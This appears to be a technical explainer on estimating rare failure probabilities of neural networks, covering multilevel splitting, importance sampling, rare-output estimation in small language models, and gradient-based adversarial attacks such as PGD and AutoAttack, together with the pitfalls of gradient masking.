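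If one perturbation in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through the sixth, then p is one in a million. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate each factor of one in ten.

The tester doesn't know in advance which levels give such convenient factors, and fresh draws almost never reach the higher ones. Webb and colleagues solve both problems with an adaptive procedure from the statistics literature:

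1. Draw N perturbations from the perturbation distribution and compute their scores. Set the running estimate to 1.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top 10% of the samples reach, or at 0 if that score is above 0.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of samples at or above the level.
4. If the level is 0, stop. The running estimate is the estimate of p, and the surviving samples are examples of failures.
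5. Otherwise, discard the samples below the level and draw N times with replacement from the survivors. This restores the original number, but with many duplicates.
6. Move every sample M times at random without letting it fall below the level, so that the duplicates spread out. Return to step 2.

The moves in step 6 follow the *Metropolis–Hastings* rule. Each move proposes a small random change to the perturbation. If the new perturbation lies outside the radius or its score is below the current level, the sample does not move. Otherwise, it moves from δ to δ′ with probability min(1, q(δ′)/q(δ)), where q is the density of the perturbation distribution. If the distribution is uniform, this probability is 1. For example, if the level is −1.2 and a noisy cat photograph has a score of −1.0, a uniform distribution allows changes within the radius that bring the score to −0.8 or −1.1, but not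 one that brings it to −1.3. Under a uniform distribution, a step between two permitted perturbations is as likely as the reverse step, so the moves leave the distribution above the level unchanged.

Tiny proposed changes leave the duplicates bunched together, and large ones nearly always fall below the level. Webb and colleagues aim for an acceptance rate of 23.4%. After each round, they halve the step size for samples with a lower rate and increase it by 2% for samples with a higher one.

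Splitting needs a graded score that rises on the way to failure. A grader that returns only "pass" or "fail" provides no intermediate levels. Splitting also wouldn't help with the earlier example of a model that fails on exactly one of a billion combinations of colour values, if all the other combinations had the same score.

If no perturbation within the radius causes a failure, the procedure as listed never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore return zero once the running estimate drops below a set threshold. Since the running estimate can only fall, the final estimate would also have been below the threshold. But the threshold isn't an upper confidence bound on p, because the samples may have missed the failures. In one experiment the threshold was $e^{-250}$, or about $3\times10^{-109}$, which takes 109 levels to reach if 10% of samples survive each level.

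### What splitting costs

With p = $10^{-6}$, N = 10,000 and 10% survival, there are six levels. If the samples at each level were independent, the estimate of each factor would have a relative variance of 0.9/(10,000 × 0.1), or 0.0009. The relative variance of the product of the six estimates would be approximately their sum, 0.0054, so the relative error would be about $\sqrt{0.0054}$, or 7.3%.

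The first level uses the 10,000 original draws. Each of the other five requires M moves per sample, and each move costs one forward pass, or run of the model. With M = 1,000 the total is about $5\times10^{7}$ runs. Plain Monte Carlo needs 1/(0.0054 × $10^{-6}$), or about $1.9\times10^{8}$, for the same error. The same calculation for other probabilities gives:

| p | Levels | Ideal relative error | Runs with splitting | Runs with plain Monte Carlo |
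|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 4 | 6.0% | $3\times10^{7}$ | $2.8\times10^{6}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | 6 | 7.3% | $5\times10^{7}$ | $1.9\times10^{8}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 9 | 9.0% | $8\times10^{7}$ | $1.2\times10^{11}$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | 12 | 10.4% | $1.1\times10^{8}$ | $9.3\times10^{13}$ |

At a failure rate of one in 10,000, splitting needs about ten times as many runs as plain sampling. At one in a million, it needs fewer runs, but by a factor of less than four. At one in a trillion, it needs about 840,000 times fewer. With 0.003 seconds per run, the speed Baluta and colleagues reported for large image networks, the one-in-a-trillion estimate would take four days with splitting and about 8,800 years with plain sampling.

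The real error is larger than the ideal one because the moved samples remain somewhat similar to their ancestors and to each other. Using 100 moves instead of 1,000 would cut the computation by a factor of ten, but it would leave the samples more similar and increase the error.

### Splitting on real networks

In the collision-network test described earlier, splitting found eight of the rarest violations, which plain sampling had missed. For the more common violations, the two methods' estimates agreed. The network has only six inputs, so formal verification could establish the correct answers. Both splitting and plain sampling returned zero for the 328 properties that no input can violate. Webb and colleagues used N = 10,000, M = 1,000, 10% survival and uniform perturbations.

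A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds and a plain run about 3 minutes. This comparison overstates the speed advantage of splitting where violations are common, because the plain runs always used ten billion draws. If a property has a violation probability of 1%, plain sampling needs fewer than 20,000 draws for a relative error of 7.3%.

In theory, a higher survival share reduces the error. At 50% survival, the one-in-a-million example takes 20 levels, and its ideal relative error falls to 4.5%. In the experiments, however, higher shares biased the estimates, and correcting this took more moves per level. At 10% survival, the number of moves made little difference on this small network.

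It made more difference on images, where Webb and colleagues used uniform perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Data and network | N | Largest M | Time with splitting | Time with plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 10,000 | 1,000 | A few minutes | About 20 minutes (5 billion draws) |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 10,000 | 2,000 | A few minutes | About 20 minutes (5 billion draws) |
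| CIFAR-100, DenseNet with about 2 million parameters | 300 | 2,000 | 5 to 15 minutes | About an hour (5 million draws) |

On MNIST, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values and needed more moves for comparable results. At the larger radii, where plain sampling found enough failures to check the estimates, the methods agreed on all three data sets. The DenseNet run used only 300 samples because no larger batch fitted in memory. At p = $10^{-6}$, its relative error would be 42% even in the ideal case. That is tolerable if the tester only needs the order of magnitude.

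In another experiment, Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier through training meant to make it provably robust at radius 0.1. Robustness at radius 0.2 improved, but at 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. The verification method used in the training ran out of memory at both larger radii, so it could not have revealed the decline.

### Replacing one sample at a time

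The *last-particle* method discards only the lowest-scoring sample, or "particle", at each step. It copies one of the others at random, moves the copy several times while keeping its score above the discarded sample's, and multiplies the running estimate by 1 − 1/N. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) use this method in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* to test whether p is below a critical probability.

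If every replacement were an independent draw above the current level, the number of replacements before all N samples fail would follow a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), where p is the model's failure probability. A model with a smaller p therefore needs more replacements on average. The tester chooses m so that a model exactly at the critical probability would reach m replacements with probability at most α. The model passes if any sample still hasn't failed after m replacements.

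With two samples, a critical probability of $10^{-10}$ and α = 1%, m is 64. Each replacement takes about 50 moves, so the test needs roughly 3,200 runs of the model. A zero-failure test with plain sampling would need 46 billion runs. Tit and colleagues report that the test needs four orders of magnitude fewer runs than Webb and colleagues' method.

That comparison is between a yes-or-no test and an estimate, and the method is useless for estimation with two samples. In the ideal case, the relative variance of the last-particle estimate is $p^{-1/N}-1$, so for p = $10^{-10}$ and N = 2 the standard error is more than 300 times p. By the Poisson formula, the two-sample test also rejects a model with p = $10^{-15}$ about a quarter of the time, even though that model is 100,000 times better than required. With 20 samples, m rises to 512, and a model with p = $10^{-12}$ passes about 96% of the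 time.

The guarantee on α is exact only as the number of moves per replacement grows without limit. If 50 moves leave a copy too close to its original, the true error probability may be higher than 1%.

For accurate estimates, replacing one sample at a time reduces the number of runs only modestly. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2018) proves that when each step replaces a fixed number of samples, the relative variance approaches ln(1/p)/N for large N. Reaching a 7.3% error at p = $10^{-6}$ then takes about 2,600 samples and, with 1,000 moves per replacement, $3.5\times10^{7}$ runs instead of $5\times10^{7}$. But these runs have to happen one after another, while the version with 10% survival can process 10,000 samples in parallel, so it will usually finish first on a graphics card despite needing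 more runs.

### Using the gradient to guide the moves

Metropolis–Hastings proposes moves in random directions, and few directions raise the score in an image with thousands of colour values. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the derivative of the score to choose better directions.

A level is a sharp cut-off, and the distribution above it doesn't indicate which direction leads to failure, so Tit and colleagues replace the levels with smooth weights. A perturbation with score s gets the weight $e^{-\beta\max(-s,0)}$, so failures always have weight 1. At β = 0, every other perturbation also has weight 1, but as β rises, the weights of those far from failure shrink towards 0. A score of −2, for example, has a weight of 0.14 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 5. The method raises β in steps, multiplies the running estimate by the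 average ratio of new to old weight at each step, and ends by multiplying by the weighted share of samples that fail.

Between steps, the samples move by *Langevin* or *Hamiltonian* Monte Carlo. A Langevin move takes one step along the gradient and adds random noise. A Hamiltonian move simulates a ball rolling over a landscape where perturbations that are likely and close to failure lie lowest. An accept-or-reject rule then corrects for simulation errors.

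Tit and colleagues compared these gradient moves with random ones on a linear model with a known failure probability. They repeated each test 200 times and counted each gradient as two model runs. At p = $10^{-6}$, the gradient helped when the budget was small, but the advantage vanished with more runs. At p = $10^{-12}$, the advantage was clear even with large budgets. The two kinds of gradient move performed about equally well. A linear model is an easy case because its gradient points the same way everywhere. Gradient moves also require access to the model's internals, which ordinary splitting does not.

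### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces the stated perturbation distribution q with another distribution, q̃, that produces failures more often. Each failure then counts with a weight equal to the ratio of the two densities:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\,s(x+\delta_i)\ge0\,]\;\frac{q(\delta_i)}{\tilde q(\delta_i)},\qquad \delta_i\sim\tilde q .$$

If q̃ makes a failure 1,000 times as likely as q does, each sample of it counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as q̃ can produce every failure that q can.

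Suppose the perturbation is a single standard normal number and the model fails whenever it is 4.75 or more, which happens about once in a million draws. The tester draws instead from a normal distribution centred on 4.75. The model now fails on half of the draws, each with a weight of 0.0000126 or less. About 1,000 draws give a relative error of 7.3%, while plain sampling would need 190 million for the same error.

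In high dimension, the weights vary too widely to be useful unless q̃ is very well chosen. Suppose the tester adds independent Gaussian noise to all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph and increases its standard deviation by 10% to cause more failures. The weight of each draw is a product of 3,072 ratios. These weights average 1, but a typical one is about $10^{-13}$, and the mean of their squares is about $2.5\times10^{20}$. Almost all of the average comes from draws so rare that the tester will never see them. With only ten values, the mean square would be 1.17. Webb and colleagues chose splitting partly because importance sampling scales poorly with dimension.

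If the tester knows where the failures are, shifting the noise towards them without widening it avoids this explosion. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, look for *dominating points*, each the most probable failing input in its part of the space, and use a mixture of normal distributions centred on these points as q̃. An optimiser can find the points one by one for piecewise-linear networks, but there may be too many of them. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes their number as "huge" for a digit classifier with just two layers of 20 neurons.

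Missing a point can make the estimate wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the model in the one-number example also fails at −4.75 and below, which doubles p to two in a million. Samples centred on +4.75 still give an estimate of one in a million with a small standard error. Draws from the other region, each with a weight of about $5\times10^{14}$, would correct the estimate, but each sample has only about a one in $10^{21}$ chance of landing there. Bai and colleagues point out that the true relative error becomes very large here.

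### Rare outputs of small language models

Language models pose an extra difficulty because text is discrete, so an input can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Wu and Hilton (2024) started this line of work in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs, such as strings of Python code fragments or Spanish words, by sampling each token independently, in order to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next one. This tests random inputs rather than perturbations of one input, but the estimation problem is the same.

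To obtain reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and gave each method a budget of 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling. They tested four methods:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) | Draws each input token separately, favouring tokens that the gradient suggests will raise the target's output |
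| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) | Changes one input token at a time in a random walk that favours whole inputs with a high output for the target |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) | Splits each of n recorded internal states into two parts and recombines them into n² artificial states, as if the parts were independent |
| Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's output and the highest output |

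Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and GLD barely improved on guessing a constant. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Often a method found no input that produced the target, so it estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that is infinite at zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve. Fitting the curve required the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

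Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this fit, corrected a bug in the QLD code, and added a splitting method that moves samples among the model's internal states, where small steps are possible. They record 65,536 states from random inputs, fit a heavy-tailed distribution to them, and run splitting with 2,000 samples and 900 Langevin moves per level. The score is the target's output minus the highest output for any other token. The gradient here comes from the fitted distribution, so it keeps the samples close to typical states, and only the levels move them towards the target.

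Parulekar and Liu also designed a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. These are the average losses for the models with one, two and four layers, where lower is better:

| Method | Equal penalties | Heavier penalty for underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670; 20,500; 4,547 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8; 2,017; 857 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800; 338,000; 538,000 |
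| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000; 285,000; 279,000 |

Importance sampling, which ranked first in the original study, now ranks last because its estimates of zero are scored without adjustment. The choice between the other two methods depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. QLD tends to overestimate, particularly for the rarest tokens. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but some of its estimates are thousands of times too low. Wu and Hilton's loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. For a factor of 1,000, the losses are 5.9 and 992, so a few very low estimates can dominate the average loss.

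Testers therefore have reason to prefer QLD if they must not overlook a dangerous output, and splitting if false alarms are just as bad. QLD's estimates were mostly too high for these models, but they are not upper confidence bounds, so this is not guaranteed to hold for other models.

The reference values are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with fewer than 20 appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently under equal penalties. Splitting had its largest advantage on the rarest tokens. It took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

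All of this evidence comes from experiments with random strings and single tokens, on models with at most four layers. For deployed language models, researchers instead sample repeatedly and extrapolate from the most extreme results they observe.

### Searching for likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures rather than estimating their probability. A learning algorithm chooses a series of perturbations, observes how close the system comes to failure, and uses a reward to guide its next attempts. In Moss (2021), *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, the reward depends on both the severity of an outcome and the likelihood of the perturbations that led to it. Moss applied the method to software that predicts aircraft trajectories, to report likely failures to the developers before deployment.

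Moss distinguishes between finding any failure and finding the most likely one. Neither gives the total failure probability. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion and a million others each have a probability of one in ten billion, the total is about one in 10,000, and the most likely failure accounts for a hundred-thousandth of it.

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues apply such a search to language models that choose a car's next action. The perturbations remove sensor readings, add noise, reorder the details in the prompt or change its instructions. A tree search looks among the 240 possible combinations for those that make the model's decisions inconsistent or dangerous. The reward treats the loss of each sensor alike, although Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester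 could penalise unlikely losses. The search shows which conditions lead to inconsistent or dangerous decisions, but estimating how often the model would fail also requires the probability of each condition.

A search for failures can still help estimate their rate. Wu and Hilton observe that any method for finding failures can supply the distribution q̃ for importance sampling, as long as the tester can compute the weights.

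### Signs of a bad estimate

Plain sampling has a known error formula, but estimates from splitting and importance sampling can be wrong by orders of magnitude and still look normal, so the tester has to check them.

**Mixing is poor** when the moves are too few or too small, so the samples at each level remain near-copies of a few survivors. The simplest check is to double M and see whether the estimate changes. Another is to count how many of the original draws have descendants among the final failures. In the ideal one-in-a-million example, about 270 of the 10,000 draws should. If only three do, the estimate is based on a very small part of the space.

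**Disconnected failure regions.** Small moves can't cross the gap between two failure regions, so if a region loses its last sample at an early level, later samples never reach it. For a classifier, the tester can check for this by comparing the wrong labels across runs. If all failures in one run are cats labelled "dog" and all failures in the next are cats labelled "fox", each run has missed at least one region. The tester can also compare the final samples with failures found by a separate search. If those failures are common, the final samples should include similar ones.

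The tester should repeat the whole procedure at least five or ten times with new random seeds and compare the spread of the estimates with the ideal error. If the runs differ by a factor of three when the formula gives 7%, the samples are far from independent. The tester should report the ordinary mean of the estimates. Tit and colleagues note that rare-event estimates tend to come out low, because most runs fall somewhat below the true value and a few fall far above it. A median or an average of logarithms would give those few high runs too little weight and tend to underestimate the failure rate.

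Repeated runs can agree and still be wrong. Parulekar and Liu ran their method five times on each of 264 tokens, and the estimates for a given token usually differed by less than a factor of two, even where all five were far too low. The runs sampled accurately from the distribution fitted to the internal states, with acceptance rates on target and samples losing their resemblance to earlier positions within about 13 moves out of 900. The fitted distribution itself probably caused the error. For strings of hexadecimal characters, 8% of the tokens tested had estimates at least 1,000 times too low with the standard heavy-tailed distribution, compared with 92% with a normal distribution.

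The tester can uncover errors in multilevel splitting by comparing it with plain sampling on an easier version of the problem, such as a larger radius at which the failure rate is about one in 1,000. If the two methods disagree there, the splitting estimate at the smaller radius can't be trusted. If they agree, that estimate may still be biased, because rarer failures involve more levels and errors accumulate. Webb and colleagues found that the number of moves mattered most for the rarest failures. The tester should therefore compare the methods at several radii, down to the smallest at which plain sampling still finds failures, and check whether the gap between them widens.

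## Why gradient attacks find failures that random samples miss

A random draw tests one perturbation and returns a single pass or fail. A gradient attack first computes how a small change in each input value would affect the loss, then changes all the values together, each in the direction that increases the loss. In an image with thousands of values, these tiny changes add up to a large effect, while random changes mostly cancel.

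### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose a classifier computes a linear score by multiplying each input value by a weight w_i and adding the results. A perturbation δ then changes the score by the sum of w_i δ_i. If no value may change by more than ε, the ℓ∞ radius, the largest increase comes from raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε.

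*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) applied this idea to neural networks, with the gradient of the loss L in place of the weights:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

where y is the correct label. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, supplies the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network. The method rests on the hypothesis that networks behave almost linearly near an input. In one experiment, a network misclassified 89.4% of the images perturbed in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

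Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs has 3,072 weights, each either 0.01 or −0.01. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the gradient attack raises the score by 0.96. Perturbations drawn uniformly from the same ℓ∞ box change the score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010, which is 96 times smaller than the attack's effect.

The advantage of gradient attacks over random sampling depends on how many input values the classifier uses. If it used only one, a uniform draw from a box with twice the radius the attack needs would cause a failure a quarter of the time.

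### Projected gradient descent

A network is not exactly linear, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide after a large step. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls arguably the most widely used attack of its kind, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

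Here α is the step size and Π is the *projection*, which replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. Despite the name, the attack climbs towards a higher loss. It works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the radius around the original image.
2. Run the network forward and backward to get the gradient of the loss.
3. Move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
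4. Project the result back into the permitted set.
5. If the label is now wrong, stop and report the perturbation. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a fixed number of steps.
6. If no step produced a failure, restart from a new random point.

For the ℓ∞ norm, projection clips each value to the permitted range. If a colour value starts at 120 on the 0–255 scale and the radius is 8, it must stay between 112 and 128. A step of 2 from 127 gives 129, which the projection sets back to 128. For the ℓ2 norm, the attack steps along the gradient itself, and if the perturbation is longer than the radius, the projection shrinks it to that length.

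Restarts help because the loss can have several peaks within the radius, and each climb may end on a different one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends using at least ten random starting points and checking that doubling the number of steps does not produce more failures.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image. The final loss values did not differ significantly, and the paper took this as a sign that a network robust to PGD would withstand every attack that uses only first derivatives. That was somewhat too optimistic, because a later attack of this kind lowered the accuracy of the paper's CIFAR-10 network under attack from the originally reported 47.04% to 44.28%.

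### What AutoAttack adds

The later attack is part of AutoAttack, a suite that Croce and Hein presented in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss function.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation radius. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

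The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. If the correct label's output exceeds every other output by 120, each wrong label has a probability below $10^{-52}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack cannot move. Dividing all the outputs by 100 would restore the gradient without changing any predicted label.

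Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is unaffected by such scaling because it divides the score (the highest wrong-class output minus the correct-class output) by the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

| Attack | Method | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Raises the usual loss | 100 steps |
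| Auto-PGD, targeted ratio loss | Pushes the image towards one chosen wrong label at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong label | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 5,000 runs of the model |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic networks from published defence papers. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than 10 percentage points.

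### What an attack proves

A successful attack proves that a failing perturbation exists, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that there are none. It also doesn't give an upper confidence bound on the failure probability, as a run of harmless random draws would, because the attack doesn't sample from a known distribution. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the share of test images for which no allowed perturbation makes the model fail, and a better attack can lower it.

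Attacks can miss failures even when nothing is wrong with the gradient. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) used the fact that common networks are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions. Their attack computes the exact nearest failure in one region, then moves to another region near the best failure found so far, checking 400 or 500 regions in all. They found that, for networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, PGD and two other established attacks had overestimated ℓ2 robustness, in some cases by a large margin.

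Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks are useful even where no attacker exists, because a powerful attack might find a failure too rare for random tests to detect. If even such an attack finds none, they consider this strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't cause a failure either. This evidence is weaker if the attack is poor at finding failures.

### The gap for a linear classifier

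A linear classifier allows an exact comparison between an attack and random noise. Write the score as

$$s(x+\delta)=s(x)+w\cdot\delta .$$

The inputs with a score of zero form a flat boundary, and the distance from x to that boundary is $r=-s(x)/\lVert w\rVert_2$. The shortest failing perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, along w, and has length r.

Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d input values. The typical length of this noise is $R=\sigma\sqrt d$. Only the part of the noise that points along w affects the score. That part is a single normal number with standard deviation σ, or R/√d, and the classifier fails when it is r or more. The failure probability is therefore

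$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r\sqrt d}{R}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, d is 3,072 and √d is 55.4:

| Typical noise length R | Failure probability | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| r, the length of the attack | about $10^{-669}$ | more than $10^{669}$ |
| 10r | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | 200 million |
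| 20r | 0.28% | about 1,100 |
| 34r | 5% | about 60 |
| 100r | 29% | 9 |

Noise ten times as long as the attack typically moves the image towards the boundary by only about 18% of the attack's length, because the noise is spread across 3,072 directions. The failure probability stays below 50% however long the noise is, since half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

The gap between random noise and gradient attacks grows with the size of the image. For a typical ImageNet input, which has 150,528 values, random noise ten times as long as the attack causes a failure with a probability of about $10^{-329}$. To reach a failure rate of 5%, the noise must be about 236 times as long as the attack.

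### Curved boundaries and noise in a subspace

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this comparison to curved boundaries and to a mixture of random noise and attack. In the mixed case, an attacker looks for the shortest failing perturbation that combines only m randomly chosen directions out of d. The attacker can use any perturbation when m = d, but only those along one random line when m = 1.

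For a linear classifier, the required length is close to

$$r\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} .$$

A random set of m directions captures about m/d of the squared length of w, so an attacker restricted to those directions can use only about √(m/d) of the slope. With 1% of the directions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one that causes a failure.

The theorem gives limits around this value. For ten classes and 307 of 3,072 directions, the required length is between 2.7r and 3.8r with a probability of at least 97.8%. The limits are much wider for a single direction, because one random line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

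For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues assume that the boundary between the correct label and each nearby wrong label is smooth and nearly flat. They measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at every point, from either side, without crossing it. This radius must be at least 5d/m times the distance from the image to that boundary, and more when m is small. The required length is then still proportional to √(d/m), with limits up to 45% wider.

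This condition requires the ball's radius to be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary for 1% of the directions, and at least 15,360 times for a single direction in a CIFAR-10 image. The researchers drew two-dimensional slices in which the boundaries looked almost flat, except where the regions of three labels meet. They did not measure the curvature in all dimensions.

They also tested the formula directly on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. When perturbations were limited to between a hundredth and a quarter of the directions, the average required length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. Both lengths came from an attack that may have missed shorter perturbations, but the agreement suggests that the formula holds well beyond linear classifiers.

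Such a restricted attack can also work with directions that aren't random. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation by combining only shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It changed the image's predicted label and was invisible to the eye.

### Predicting the nearest failure from the noise error rate

Fawzi and colleagues emphasise that a classifier can withstand random noise even when its boundary is very close. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, read the same relationship in the opposite direction. If a model fails on a measurable share of noisy images, a failure must lie close to the original. Solving the linear formula for the distance gives

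$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, the predicted distance to the nearest failure is 0.23. In a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest failure should be more than 20 times closer to the original image than the failures found by random sampling.

A stress test can therefore provide a rough estimate of worst-case robustness. Suppose the noise that caused 12 failures in 1,000 draws on the cat photograph was Gaussian with σ = 0.1. The Clopper–Pearson interval for p runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%, so the predicted distance is between 0.20 and 0.25. The distance changes slowly with p, so even a small test gives a fairly precise prediction. For the same reason, reducing the failure rate from 1% to one in a million would only double the distance.

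A random test that finds no failures can still miss failures close to the original input. After 1,000 draws without a failure, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate p is 0.3%. Even if the decision boundary is flat, this bound rules out only failures closer than 2.75σ, which is about a twentieth of the typical noise length in a CIFAR-10 image. Ten billion draws without a failure would raise that distance to about a ninth of the noise length.

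To test the prediction on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a failure rate of 1%, then used PGD to search for the nearest failure. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to the failure PGD found was close to the linear prediction, both in ordinary networks and in those trained on noisy images.

One of their ImageNet examples also shows that the prediction can be misleading. With noise of σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the versions of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted, another attack found an error only 0.024 away.

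### Where the flat-boundary picture breaks

For the original image, the formula is an approximation without a guarantee. Suppose a model fails on exactly the longest 1% of noise perturbations. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 input values, these perturbations are all longer than 5.7, so the nearest failure is more than 5.7 from the original image, while the formula predicts a distance of 0.23.

For any model and any shape of boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far the *noisy* images typically are from a failure. If the model fails on a share p of them, with p below one half, their median distance to the nearest failure is at most −σΦ⁻¹(p). In the imagined case, the typical noisy image is 5.54 from the original but at most about 0.16 from the nearest failure.

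Training against attacks can also disrupt the relationship between a network's failure rate under noise and the distance to its nearest failures. Ford and colleagues' attack-trained CIFAR-10 network had its nearest failures farther away than the formula predicted. A similarly trained network for handwritten digits resisted small ℓ∞ perturbations but was less accurate under noise than an ordinary network, scoring 78.2% against the ordinary network's 96.9% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, and 27.5% against 81.4% under "pepper" noise. It had apparently learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, which cancels small changes but not large ones.

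*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that its results falsify the assumption of local linearity behind the original explanation of the fast gradient sign method. An image and its perturbed version usually lay in different linear regions of the network, and the path between them crossed more such regions than a path in a random direction. This doesn't refute the results on noise, because those require a nearly flat boundary rather than a linear output, and many small linear pieces can still form a nearly flat surface.

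### When the gradient misleads

A gradient attack needs a gradient that points towards failure. *Gradient masking* occurs when a model has no such gradient although failing perturbations remain nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can cause it:

| Problem | Typical cause | Remedy for the tester |
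|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no useful derivative, such as rounding | Run the step normally going forward, but use a smooth substitute to compute the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the input or network at each run | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Very long chains of computation | Rewrite the search in variables that avoid the chain |

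Rounding is the clearest example of this problem. If a defence rounds each colour value to one of eight levels before classification, a tiny change almost never alters the rounded value. The derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere, so PGD stays where it started. A larger change still moves values to another level and can cause a failure. To give PGD a usable gradient, the tester can compute it as if the rounding step left its input unchanged.

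Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Using the remedies in the table, they completely defeated six of these seven and partly defeated the other.

Masking can affect one attack but not another. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with 89.48% robust accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss and 0% against Auto-PGD with the ratio loss. On another network, robust accuracy was 39.99% and 32.34% against the same two attacks, but only 20.44% against Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

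### Random sampling as a check on the attack

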